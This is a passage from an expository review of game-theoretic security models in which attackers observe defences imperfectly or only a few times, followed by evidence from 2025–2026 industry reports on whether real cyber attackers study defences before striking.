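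Computer security often resembles the tournament in this respect. An attacker may know that a company's policy is to install every update within a week, but not which updates failed. The attacker can then find those failures with a scan, even if the company doesn't know about them.

### Commitment has value only if looking has value

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain the results on noise and cost with one principle. If the follower is free to ignore a report or decide not to look, the leader gains from commitment only if the follower gains from the information. To isolate the follower's gain, they consider a game in which the leader does not know whether the follower has seen its choice, and compare how well informed and uninformed followers do in the same equilibrium. Both do equally well if the leader's choice is certain.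 The informed follower can do better if the leader mixes or has private information that affects its choice.

They argue that nobody can be absolutely certain about another person's behaviour, so outside the theory information almost always has some value. A small change to Bagwell's example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the leader tries to play S but plays C by mistake 2% of the time, and the report is 99% accurate. A report of C is now about twice as likely to come from a real mistake (0.02 × 0.99) as from a reporting error (0.98 × 0.01), so the follower believes it and plays C. Because the follower now acts on every report, the leader has good reason to keep trying to play S. The leader's occasional mistakes therefore allow commitment to a definite choice to survive, and defenders who misconfigure servers and miss updates make mistakes at least this often.

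The type of imperfection also matters. If the follower sometimes sees the leader's choice perfectly and otherwise sees nothing, it cannot dismiss what it sees as an error. In one of Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's examples, the leader gets 6 in the simultaneous game and 7 with perfect observation. It still gets 7 if the follower sees its choice at least 3/4 of the time, and gets 6 if the probability is below 2/3. In experiments of this kind in *Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002), leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their choices, but did not exploit the advantage fully.

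### Choosing how closely to look

An intruder can usually choose how much information to gather, not just whether to pay for perfect information. A quick scan takes little effort but is unreliable, while weeks of careful probing reveal more. Pelosse models this choice in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, using a contest like Morgan and Várdy's. The follower chooses a precision between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it sees the leader's actual effort. Otherwise, it sees a random false reading that it can't tell from a true one. Greater precision costs more, and perfect precision is prohibitively expensive.

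If the leader's effort is predictable, the follower still has no reason to incur the cost of observing it, and commitment is worthless. But when the leader is more likely to win, Pelosse finds equilibria in which it randomizes its effort and keeps the whole value of commitment. The leader even earns more than if the follower could observe its effort perfectly at no cost, because it can benefit from the follower's uncertainty.

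This result relies on special assumptions, including that when the leader mixes, false readings follow the same probabilities as the leader's own mixture. That need not be true of a network scan. Pelosse also suggests thinking of the leader as leaving the random draw to a trustworthy third party, which addresses the temptation that prevents mixing in Morgan and Várdy's contests. A security team does something similar when it lets software draw its patrol or sensor schedule and never overrides the result.

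### What carries over to security

Bagwell's leader makes one definite choice in a game that is played once, and the follower gets a noisy view of that choice. A defender in a standard security game commits to probabilities instead, so noise can affect the attacker's view of either the probabilities or the action drawn from them. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) study zero-sum games in which the follower knows the leader's mixed strategy and gets a noisy observation of the action, and they prove that an equilibrium always exists. Noise in the attacker's view of the action helps the defender. When the company tosses a coin to place one sensor on one of two equally valuable servers, an attacker whose information about the sensor's position is right with probability a can attack the server that seems unprotected and succeed with probability a.

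Noise in the attacker's view of the probabilities can hurt the defender, for the reason Bagwell gives. The company with unequal servers A and B does best to monitor A with probability 2/3 or slightly more, so that the attacker chooses B. If the attacker were certain to attack B and would ignore any evidence about the sensor, the company would be tempted to move the sensor to B permanently. An attacker who foresaw this would no longer be certain to choose B, and the two sides would be back in the simultaneous game. Even then, the company would still monitor A with probability 2/3, and its expected loss would rise only from 2/3 to 3/4.

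The damage can be much greater when the best commitment is not an equilibrium strategy. In the example with four targets and paired coverage, the defender gets 9.5 by committing to cover the first pair only half the time, but −2 in the simultaneous game. Once the attacker is sure of the commitment and stops checking it, the defender gains by covering the first pair all the time, so a defender who relies on such a commitment needs attackers to keep checking.

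Long-term defenders have some protection from this problem. If a defender secretly changes its probabilities, evidence of the change builds up every day, and only an attacker who was certain of the defender's policy could keep dismissing it as noise. If attackers think there is even a small chance that the defender always sticks to its policy, a patient defender facing a series of separate attackers can do about as well as it would by committing publicly. This assumes that later attackers can find out what the defender did earlier, which is more plausible for airport patrols than for the settings of a private network.

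### Attackers who miss small differences

Even an attacker who takes the evidence seriously may not measure it precisely enough for a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The small adjustments that break ties in the defender's favour work only if the attacker notices them.

In the server example, raising the coverage of A from 2/3 to 0.67 gives the attacker an expected payoff of 0.34 from B and 0.32 from A. An attacker who observes the coverage accurately therefore attacks B, and the company's expected loss is 0.67. But an attacker who estimates the coverage at 0.66 expects 0.32 from B and 0.36 from A, and so attacks A, which raises the company's expected loss to 0.99. If the company keeps the coverage at exactly 2/3 and the attacker's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the average loss is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 5/6, which is worse than the expected loss of 3/4 in the simultaneous game.

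The company can allow for such errors with a larger margin. If the attacker's estimate may be off by up to e, the company should set the coverage of A just above 2/3 + e, which raises its expected loss to about 2/3 + e.

| Largest error in the attacker's estimate | Coverage of A | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.02 | 0.687 | 0.687 |
| 0.05 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 0.083 or more | 0.75 | 0.75 |

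At a coverage of 3/4, the company loses 3/4 on average whichever server the attacker chooses, so a larger margin would leave it worse off. The company can therefore gain from steering the attacker only if the attacker's estimate is accurate to within about eight percentage points.

A margin can be far more valuable when the attacker's choice matters more to the defender. In the example with four targets, covering the first pair half the time gives the defender 9.5 if the attacker chooses the first target, but −2.5 if the attacker slightly overestimates the coverage and chooses the second. Covering the pair 40% of the time lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.1, and the attacker still chooses the first target even after overestimating the coverage by almost ten percentage points.

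Some defenders cannot create a margin at all, because their resources cover fixed groups of targets. The defender in Guo and colleagues' four-schedule example had this problem, and had to switch to a quite different mixture to secure about −1/2. Even that figure assumes that the attacker observes the mixture accurately. To allow for errors in the attacker's estimate, the defender would have to accept somewhat less.

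## What changes if the attacker has only a few observations?

Someone who watches an airport for three weeks sees 21 daily draws from the checkpoint policy and has to infer the policy from them. A sample this small can mislead them even if they record every checkpoint correctly. For example, if the police guard a road half the time, someone who checks it on ten days has a 17% chance of finding it guarded on three or fewer. In Bagwell's game, by contrast, the follower received a faulty report of a single choice.

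Twenty scans of an unchanged network still count as one observation, since they show only one draw.

### A prior, a few observations and an attack

*Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) models an attacker who has only a few observations. In its example, the attacker drives around the entrances to Los Angeles airport on 20 days and attacks a week later. The model has four steps.

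1. The defender chooses a mixed strategy. It knows what the attacker believes beforehand (the prior) and how many observations, τ, the attacker will make.
2. The attacker sees τ complete deployments, each drawn independently from the mixture.
3. The attacker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The prior gives each deployment i a weight w(i), and the weights add up to W. After seeing deployment i on o(i) occasions, the attacker believes that the defender uses it with probability (w(i) + o(i)) / (W + τ).
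4. The attacker chooses the target with the highest expected payoff under these beliefs.

The prior works like W imaginary observations made before the real ones. The defender doesn't know when the surveillance happens, so it uses the same mixed strategy throughout.

### Why a second look can hurt the attacker

Suppose there are two targets, worth 1 and 0.99, and one guard. The attacker gets the value of an unguarded target and nothing from a guarded one, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The defender guards target 1 with probability x, and the attacker's prior gives each deployment a weight of 1.

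An attacker who makes one observation always attacks the target that was unguarded at the time. With probability x it sees the guard at target 1 and attacks target 2, which costs the defender 0.99x on average. Otherwise it attacks target 1, which costs 1 − x. The expected loss is

0.99x² + (1 − x)²,

which is smallest at x ≈ 0.503. The defender's payoff is then −0.497.

With two observations, the attacker may see the guard once at each target. It then considers both equally well guarded and attacks target 1, which is worth slightly more. It attacks target 2 only after seeing the guard at target 1 twice, so the expected loss is

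0.99x · x² + (1 − x)(1 − x²).

The best x is now about 0.61, and An and colleagues give the defender's payoff as −0.469. The defender has gained because the attacker's second observation often produces a tie. After a tie, the attack goes to target 1, where the defender can add coverage in advance. A third observation would make ties impossible, and the defender's payoff would fall back to about −0.497.

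The attacker does worse here only because it applies the updating rule without considering what a defender who knew the rule would do. If it ignored its observations and played its equilibrium strategy from the simultaneous game, attacking target 1 with probability 0.497, it would gain 0.497 on average whatever the defender did. The example therefore does not show that information harms an attacker who reasons about the defender.

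Extra observations can also reduce the number of targets worth guarding. In another example, two targets are worth 1.3 each and a third is worth 1. An attacker who makes two observations may see the guard once at each of the more valuable targets and then prefer the third, so the defender should guard the third about 16% of the time. If the attacker makes three observations, no set of them would make the attacker choose the third target, so the defender should leave it unguarded.

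### What the defender gains by counting observations

An and colleagues measured the benefit of planning for limited surveillance in randomly generated games with five targets, one resource and payoffs between −100 and 100. The table shows how much payoff the defender loses, on average over 100 games, by planning for the wrong number of observations.

| Observations the attacker makes | Defender plans for 1 | Defender plans for 5 | Defender plans for 10 | Defender plans for a fully informed attacker |
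|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

Overestimating the number of observations the attacker makes usually harms the defender less than underestimating it by the same amount. A defender who plans for one observation when the attacker makes ten does worse than one who assumes full information. The results were similar with payoffs from the airport's dog patrols, which had one dog unit for eight terminals.

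These gains depend heavily on the attacker's prior. In the experiments' standard settings, the prior gives each of the five deployments a weight of 11, so the attacker starts as if it had already made 55 observations, 11 of each deployment. After ten real observations, 85% of its belief still comes from the prior, which the defender knows exactly. The gains were smaller when the prior came from the equilibrium of a zero-sum version of the game, as it might if the attacker had thought about the defender's problem.

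### When each observation has a price

Real attackers also decide how long to watch. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) added this decision to the model. Each observation reduces the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount c, which represents the delay and the risk of getting caught. After each observation, the attacker compares the expected payoff from attacking now with the expected payoff from observing again and acting optimally from then on.

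In the game with targets worth 1 and 0.99, suppose each observation reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.05. Before observing, the attacker expects 0.5 from attacking target 1. After one observation, it will expect about 0.66 from attacking the target it saw unguarded, a gain of about 0.16, which exceeds the 0.05 reduction. A second observation would add less than 0.002 by itself, and even the chance of learning more later would not make up for another 0.05 reduction, so the attacker attacks after one observation.

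New observations change the attacker's beliefs less and less, while their price stays the same, so the attacker must eventually stop. Let M be the largest difference, at any one target, between the attacker's payoffs from success and failure. An and colleagues prove that the attacker always attacks at once after more than

M/c − W − 1

observations. With M = 20, c = 0.4 and W = 5, the limit is 44. The attacker's best plan can then be worked out backwards from the longest possible surveillance. Since the plan depends only on what the attacker has seen and believes, the defender can compute it first and then choose the best mixture against it.

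In random games with payoffs between −10 and 10, a defender who planned for this stopping rule did better at every observation cost tested than one who assumed a fixed number of observations, who in turn did better than one who assumed full information. This ranking is unsurprising, because the simulated attackers followed exactly the rule that the first defender had planned for. More usefully, it held when the defender overestimated the cost by up to 0.2. The exact methods became impractical beyond about 15 possible deployments, far fewer than the air marshals have to consider.

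### What a defender loses by assuming full information

A defender may not know how many observations an attacker will make. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia argue in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* that a defender in a zero-sum game often doesn't need to know. They compare the payoff of a "lazy" defender, who plans for a fully informed attacker, with that of a defender who knows the true number of observations and plans for it. The attacker in their model has no prior and assumes the defender's strategy matches the frequencies it has observed.

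Let m be the number of defensive resources, d the largest number of targets that one resource can cover at once, and k the number of observations. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the lazy defender's loss is at most of order √(ln(mdk)/k). This bound does not depend on the total number of targets.

1. Let V be the lazy defender's payoff against a fully informed attacker. By the worst-case argument for zero-sum games, the lazy defender gets at least V whatever the attacker believes.
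2. The remaining question is how far above V the better-informed defender can get. Suppose the true coverage of the attacked target exceeds its observed frequency by at most ε. The defender then gets at most 2ε more than if the observed frequencies had been its real strategy. Against that strategy the attacker's choice would be a best response, so the defender would get at most V.
3. In k observations, the attacker can see at most mdk different targets guarded. At least one of the mdk + 1 most valuable targets therefore looks completely unguarded, and the attacker never chooses a less valuable one.
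4. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, shows that the true coverage of a given target exceeds its observed frequency by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2ε²k). With ε = √(ln(mdk + 1)/k), the chance that this happens to any of the mdk + 1 targets is at most 1/(mdk + 1), and it can then raise the defender's payoff by at most 2.

The lazy defender's loss is therefore at most

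2√(ln(mdk + 1)/k) + 2/(mdk + 1).

For five resources that each cover one target, the formula gives these limits:

| Observations | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 365 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 |

This guarantee is too weak to be of much use when surveillance is short. After 20 daily visits, the limit on the loss is almost half the payoff range, and it takes about eleven years of daily visits to fall to 0.10. The true loss may be much smaller. Blum and colleagues construct games in which it is roughly 0.16/√k after k observations, or about 0.035 after 20, far below the limit. The "loss" is also only a missed opportunity, since the lazy defender still gets at least the payoff it planned for.

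That opportunity can be large when the attacker makes very few observations. Suppose one guard protects 100 targets, two of which are slightly more valuable than the rest, and the defender only wants to catch the attacker. A lazy defender spreads the guard almost evenly and catches about 1% of attackers. If the attacker looks only once, the defender can do much better by tossing a coin to decide which of the two valuable targets to guard. The attacker sees the guard at one of them, attacks the other, and gets caught half the time.

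This trick quickly stops working as the attacker makes more observations. An attacker who looks twice has an even chance of seeing the guard at both valuable targets, and can then attack one of the other 98 with no risk of being caught. The chance of catching the attacker halves with each extra observation and is below 1% after seven. Blum and colleagues use a more elaborate version to prove that the gap can stay near 1/2 for any k, but the number of targets the defender must be able to cover at once rises from at least ten for three observations to about 69 billion for 20.

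They also show that the theorem does not limit the percentage loss. If the lazy defender's payoff is zero and the better-informed defender gets slightly more, the ratio between them is infinite even though the difference is small.

### Sampling errors in other games

The theorem fails when the game is not zero-sum, because an attacker's mistake can then hurt the defender. In Blum and colleagues' counterexample, the attacker gets 1 from an unguarded target and 0 from a guarded one. The defender gets 1 from an attack on target 1 if it was guarded and 0 if it wasn't, and gets 0 from an attack on target 2 if it was guarded and −1 if it wasn't. Against a fully informed attacker, the defender guards each target half the time and gets 1/2 on average, because the attacker breaks the tie between targets in the defender's favour and attacks target 1.

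An attacker who makes an odd number of observations always sees one target guarded less often than the other, and each is equally likely to be that one. The defender therefore expects 1/2 half the time and −1/2 the other half, an average of 0. By guarding target 1 slightly less than half the time, it could lead an attacker with many observations to choose target 1 almost always, and would get nearly 1/2. (The paper puts the extra coverage on target 1, which would send the attack to target 2, but the argument works the other way round.)

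What the lazy defender lacks here is a margin for error, and it can add one without knowing k exactly. The company with two unequal servers needs such a margin too. If it sets the coverage of A at 0.67, its expected loss is about 0.8 whether the attacker makes 10, 100 or 1,000 observations and trusts the observed frequency. It can do better with more coverage:

| Observations | Best coverage of A | Company's expected loss |
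|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | just over 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the attacker has only ten observations, the company gains almost nothing by trying to steer the attacker and might as well choose a coverage of 3/4, which guarantees it 0.75. Even if the attacker has 100 observations, the company gets only about a fifth of the benefit it would get from facing a fully informed attacker.

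Blum and colleagues point out that the random games in the 2012 experiments were not zero-sum, so the large gains there do not contradict their theorem. The attacker's strong prior in those experiments also matters, because the attacker in Blum and colleagues' model has no prior.

### People choosing between guarded doors

Bayes' rule may be a poor description of how people use a few observations. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, base their model on a finding from psychology. People who know nothing about a set of possibilities tend to treat them as equally likely, and they move away from this starting point too slowly as evidence arrives. If the defender uses deployment i with probability x(i), and there are N possible deployments, the attacker acts as if the probability were

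x′(i) = α/N + (1 − α)·x(i).

The number α measures this anchoring. It is 1 for an attacker who has seen nothing and should approach 0 as observations accumulate. With three guards and eight doors, an attacker who treats all deployments as equally likely expects each door to be guarded 37.5% of the time. At α = 0.5, a door that always has a guard seems guarded 69% of the time, and one that never has a guard seems guarded 19% of the time.

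The COBRA algorithm combines anchoring with the assumption that an attacker may choose any option that seems nearly as good as the best. It chooses a defence against whichever of these options would hurt the defender most.

To test it, they turned the airport problem into a game in which three pirates guard eight doors and a player tries to steal treasure from behind one of them. The players knew all the payoffs. Before choosing a door, they saw either zero, five or 20 of the pirates' past positions, or the exact probability of a guard at each door. The game had four sets of payoffs, the fourth of which was zero-sum. Across all the experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games. The players in the main experiments were engineering students, who won or lost 15 cents per point.

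In the first set of payoffs, when players saw the exact probabilities, ARMOR's algorithm earned the pirates an average of −2.19, compared with a predicted 0.39. One version of COBRA earned −0.33. Only 12.5% of players chose the door assumed in the ARMOR prediction, the same share as random choice among eight doors would give. But players could choose well without picking that door, because the algorithm's strategy left six doors worth about 1.4 each to them. The pirates' payoffs from attacks on those six doors ranged from 0.39 to −4.57, so much of the algorithm's failure came from the assumption that players would break near-ties in the pirates' favour.

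Anchoring explained the players' choices best when they had seen nothing. In all four sets of payoffs, the pirates then did best by assuming α = 1. In the second set, this raised their average from −1.46 to 0.70. They always guarded the three doors with the largest prizes, and most players chose one of those. The same strategy would do very badly against anyone who watched, since the pirates would lose 10 if a player chose one particular unguarded door.

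COBRA's advantage over ARMOR's algorithm was statistically significant in the first three sets when players had no observations. One version of COBRA also did significantly better in the first two sets combined in each of the other conditions. In the third set, the results were inconclusive with five or 20 observations, and ARMOR's algorithm did better when players knew the probabilities. In the zero-sum game, COBRA had a significant advantage only with five observations. Pita and colleagues designed the first three sets so that small deviations by the players would hurt the pirates, so the experiments may exaggerate how much a defender would typically gain.

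One result doesn't fit the anchoring theory well. Players who knew the exact probabilities should have had an α of 0, but in the three games that were not zero-sum, the pirates did better by assuming a moderate value. Pita and colleagues suggest that complicated strategies may be hard to reason about. It is also possible that a higher α helps by changing which doors are nearly tied, whether or not people anchor.

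In *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011) gave players five observations. They added anchoring to a different model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. The best versions with anchoring earned more than the version without it in all four sets of payoffs. None of the differences was statistically significant, and choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results favours the model with more settings to try.

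### Planning for a limited amount of error

A defender can also avoid modelling the attacker's reasoning and assume only that errors have a limit. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*, by Yin, Jain and colleagues, does this with an algorithm called RECON. The actual coverage of a target may differ from the planned coverage by up to *a*, for example because a dog unit gets called away, and the coverage the attacker perceives may differ from the actual coverage by up to *b*.

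For any plan, RECON finds every target that could look best to the attacker under some combination of errors within these limits. It then assumes that the attacker hits whichever of these targets is worst for the defender when the target's coverage is reduced by the full amount a. RECON chooses the plan with the highest worst-case payoff. If both limits are 0, this plan is the ordinary best commitment. If a is 0 and b is 1, the attacker could believe anything, and RECON gives the maximin strategy.

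In Yin and colleagues' example, the attacker gets 1 from attacking either of two targets if it is unguarded and −1 if it is guarded. The defender gets 10 from an attack on target 1 if it is guarded and 0 if it is not, and 0 or −10 respectively from an attack on target 2. With one guard, the defender's best commitment is to cover each target half the time, which yields 5 if the attacker, who is indifferent between the targets, chooses target 1. If the attacker perceives target 2 as even slightly less protected, he attacks it instead and the defender's payoff drops to −5. Allowing for an observation error of 0.1, RECON covers target 1 just under 40% of the time and target 2 just over 60%. The attacker then always chooses target 1, and the defender gets about 4.

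An execution error of the same size is worse for the defender. The defender needs the same margin to steer the attack, but target 1 may actually have only 30% coverage, so the guaranteed payoff is about 3.

In random games with 80 targets and payoffs between −10 and 10, errors of 0.01 could reduce the ordinary commitment's payoff from 2.9 to −7.0. When both errors could be as large as 0.1, RECON guaranteed −0.7, compared with −4.1 for the maximin strategy and −8.4 for COBRA. RECON necessarily does best in this comparison, because it optimises the worst-case payoff that the test measures.

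In *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games*, Jain, Yin and colleagues simulated attackers who made between 10 and 200 observations. With ten targets and 100 observations, the defender earned 0.56 using RECON with an allowance for errors of 0.01, −0.73 using RECON with an allowance for errors of 0.1, and −0.15 using COBRA. Planning for large errors protected the defender against unlikely combinations of them but reduced the average payoff too much.

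How much error the defender should allow for in the attacker's estimate depends on how many observations the attacker makes. If a target is guarded half the time, the attacker's estimate is within 0.1 of the truth only 66% of the time after ten observations, but at least 94% of the time after 100. In Yin and colleagues' two-target example, the attacker makes ten observations and treats the observed frequencies as the true ones. If the defender's plan allows for no error, the defender's average payoff is 0, assuming that the attacker is equally likely to choose either target after a tied count. Allowing for an error of 0.1 raises the average to 1.9, and allowing for 0.2 raises it to 2.4. Allowing for 0.3 lowers it to 1.9 again, because the defender leaves target 1 unguarded 80% of the time to prevent a mistake that the attacker would rarely make.

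## Do real attackers study defences before they strike?

In the models of noise and sampling error, the attacker always tries to watch the defence. These models describe a real attacker only if that attacker looks at the defences, learns something accurate about them, and chooses a different target or method because of it. In the two-server example, an intruder would have to probe the company's network, get a roughly correct idea of how often the sensor is on A, and attack B for that reason. If the intruder doesn't look, badly misjudges that frequency, or would have attacked B anyway, the company gains little by revealing its probabilities. Most of the evidence on real attackers supports one or two of these steps without settling the others.

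### An assumption that came from terrorism

The assumption that attackers observe defences before striking came from models of terrorism. An and colleagues assume that such an attacker cannot observe the current day's deployment and immediately attack in response. They base this on past cases and security experts' advice, and explain that a group with limited resources would struggle to prepare a separate plan for every deployment it might find.

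This reasoning doesn't apply well to computer networks. Someone can probe a company's computers from another country, and a program can act on what it finds within seconds. This makes defences easier to study than they are at an airport, but it also makes it easier to attack without studying them. An attacker who can try every network at no risk doesn't need to find out beforehand which ones are vulnerable.

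### Intruders who choose their victims

Some of the best recent evidence on targeted intrusions comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant, a Google-owned company, spent investigating break-ins in 2025. It reports that some espionage groups deliberately target routers and other devices at the edge of a network, which usually cannot run the detection software that protects laptops and servers. These groups clearly take defences into account when they choose a method, but they don't need to study a particular victim to do so, because anyone in the trade knows that routers rarely run such software. They are responding to what most organisations do, whereas the follower in a Stackelberg game responds to a particular defender.

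The evidence on ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, is more specific. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that these groups now map where an organisation keeps its backups and retrieve the encryption settings before they delete the copies. All three steps are present, since the intruders look, learn enough to find the backups, and act on what they learn. They observe the actual set-up rather than a set of probabilities, so these cases fit the model in which the attacker sees the realised deployment. This reconnaissance happens after the break-in, so it helps an intruder decide what to do inside a network but doesn't explain why the intruder chose that organisation.

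Intruders often have plenty of time to look around once they are inside. The median time to discovery was 122 days in the espionage cases, compared with 14 days across all cases. An intruder who stays that long could in principle see 122 daily draws of a moving defence, many more than the 20 visits in the airport example. We don't know how much of that time intruders spend studying defences rather than stealing data or keeping quiet.

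Changes in how intruders get in are harder to interpret. Fraudulent emails were the way in for 14% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024 and only 6% in 2025, while fraudulent phone calls rose to 11%. Kutscher explains this as a response to better automatic filters. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) instead attributes it to people getting better at spotting fake emails, and reports that fraudulent calls and texts have a 40% higher success rate than emails. Both explanations suggest that attackers changed their method because of a defence, but these are shares of successful intrusions, so email's share would also fall if filters blocked more emails while criminals sent just as many. The rise in phone calls is better evidence that attackers adapted, since calling takes extra effort. Even so, criminals could have learned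 from their own results that emails were failing, without examining anyone's filters.

Many ransomware attacks start without the attacker choosing a victim. Mandiant describes groups that gain footholds in large numbers of organisations by opportunistic means, such as malicious advertisements, and then pass the access on to other groups. In 2025, 30% of ransomware cases began with an earlier compromise of this sort, up from 15% the year before. The median time between the first break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance.

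For these attacks, the order of moves changes partway through. Whoever places the advertisement knows nothing about the defences of the companies whose employees will click on it, so this stage is close to a simultaneous game. The second group can then use the access whenever it likes and study the network from inside. Where a company puts its sensors may affect what the second group does, but cannot affect whether the first group gets in by chance. Mandiant's figures can't be used to estimate what share of all intrusions begin this way, because they cover only investigations of what Mandiant calls targeted attack activity.

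### Attacks that leave no record

An attacker who studies a defence and goes elsewhere never appears in an incident report. These missing cases can badly distort any estimate of how many attackers study defences before they strike.

Attack records can understate or overstate the share of would-be intruders who study defences first. Suppose 100 would-be intruders consider a well-defended company, and 50 of them study its defences. Forty of these 50 give up, and everyone else attacks. The company records 60 attacks, only ten of them by people who looked first, so an analyst would put the share at 17% instead of the true 50%. Now suppose the same 100 people consider a badly defended company. The same 50 study its defences, but this time all 100 attack. Those who looked succeed 80% of the time and the others 20%, which makes 40 successful break-ins by the first group and ten by the second. An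 analyst who investigated only successful break-ins would put the share at 80%, although it is still 50%.

Mandiant's cases resemble the second situation, since companies call in investigators after someone has got in. The cases probably overstate how much the average attacker studies defences, and they can't show how many attackers a visible defence has driven away. This gap is serious because a visible commitment is meant to steer attackers away. To measure that effect, researchers need data on attacks across a whole population of possible victims, like the data that exist for hidden car trackers.

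Some reconnaissance is also missing from the records of attacks that do take place. In cases involving one stealthy backdoor, intruders stayed for an average of 393 days, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. By the time anyone investigates, the logs showing how the intruder first looked around have been deleted.

### The work-averse attacker

Mass attackers, who go after large numbers of machines instead of chosen victims, seem to pay little attention to any one defender. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) tried to explain why web attackers were using only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities then listed in public databases. They argue that an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, takes a lot of work to develop but very little to reuse, so attackers put off developing a new one as long as the old one still brings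 in enough.

In their model there are N machines, and the attacker's existing exploits work on a fraction θ of them. A new exploit would raise this fraction to θ′. Each compromised machine earns the attacker r per day, owners patch their machines at a rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at a rate δ. The new exploit opens up N(θ′ − θ) extra machines, and the income from them shrinks as their owners install patches. Its total value is therefore

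rN(θ′ − θ) / (λ + δ),

which the attacker compares with the cost of developing it, C. Suppose there are a million machines, the new exploit would work on an extra 2% of them, each machine earns one cent a day, and λ + δ is 0.01 per day. The extra 20,000 machines bring in $200 a day at first, and the exploit is worth $20,000. If it costs $30,000 to develop, a profit-seeking attacker won't bother, even though the flaw is real and nobody has fixed it.

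A second flaw in the same version of a program affects the same machines as the first, so θ′ equals θ and a second exploit adds nothing. Allodi and colleagues therefore predict that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version. They also predict that these attackers will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and will introduce new exploits more than 100 days apart. These gaps come from an extra condition that they place on the attacker's marginal profit. Under the formula above alone, an attacker would immediately develop any exploit worth more than it costs.

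To test the predictions, they used records that they extracted in 2013 from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers and up to three years of attacks. For each pair of attacks on similar machines, they noted which flaw each attack targeted and the time between them, which gave about 2.3 million observations.

In all four categories of software they examined, the later attack most often targeted the same flaw as the earlier one. A different flaw became more likely only after about 800 days, and even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Two flaws in Internet Explorer 7 seemed to break the rule of one exploit per version, but the code for one exploit was little more than a rearranged copy of the code for the other, so the second had taken almost no extra work. For server software the results were mixed, and about as many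 attacks moved to a new version as used another flaw in the same version.

These findings bear on the third step, whether attackers change what they do. The attackers in the model respond to the average rate of patching across all machines, over periods of years. A company that installs a patch stops the attack on its own machines but has no noticeable effect on what attackers do next, so a mass attacker of this kind isn't following any particular defender's move.

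Other explanations are possible. Perhaps only a few people have the skill to write reliable exploits, and they work as fast as they can. Allodi and colleagues doubt this, because many sellers compete in underground markets. Or perhaps attackers have trouble finding suppliers for everything an attack requires. The researchers couldn't link attacks to individuals, so they couldn't observe anyone deciding to wait. Their statistical model also explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Symantec recorded only the attacks its products recognised, so the data probably miss some new exploits and make attackers look more repetitive than they were.

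The data are also old, but more recent figures still show attackers using a small share of known flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first emerged in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4% of the number of new flaws published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that confirmed exploitation was concentrated in a few types of weakness.

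Garrity's company, VulnCheck, also puts real, vulnerable machines on the internet to see who attacks them. Attackers have no particular reason to choose these machines, so an attack on one suggests that someone is trying an exploit on whatever they can reach. VulnCheck saw attacks on them through 61 of the 495 flaws. Its machines may not have run the software affected by the other 434, so we can't conclude that attackers used those flaws more selectively.

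### Do attackers react to a published patch?

A software patch is an unusually visible defence. By publishing it, the maker tells everyone, including attackers, that earlier versions have a weakness. If attackers study defences closely, they should start exploiting many flaws soon after the patches are published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the age of each of 495 flaws when exploitation was first detected.

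| Time from publication of the flaw to first known exploitation | Share of the 495 flaws |
|---|---|
| None (exploited on or before the day of publication) | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 11.1% |

The flaws in the second row are consistent with attackers reading the announcement and acting on it. Most of those in the first row are not, because someone was already exploiting them before the announcement. Almost 30% of the flaws were more than a year old. Attackers who turn to a flaw that late are relying on the many owners who never installed the patch, rather than racing to respond to it.

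Kutscher puts the mean time to exploitation for 2025 at about −7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out. Garrity's median is 80 days after publication, down from 120 days in 2025. The two figures are compatible because a few flaws that attackers exploited long before the patch can pull a mean below zero without moving the median much, and Mandiant also sees more of the skilled groups who find flaws for themselves. When exploitation comes before the patch, the software maker is responding to the attacker, so a negative figure doesn't show that attackers now respond faster to defences, though it is sometimes quoted as proof that they do.

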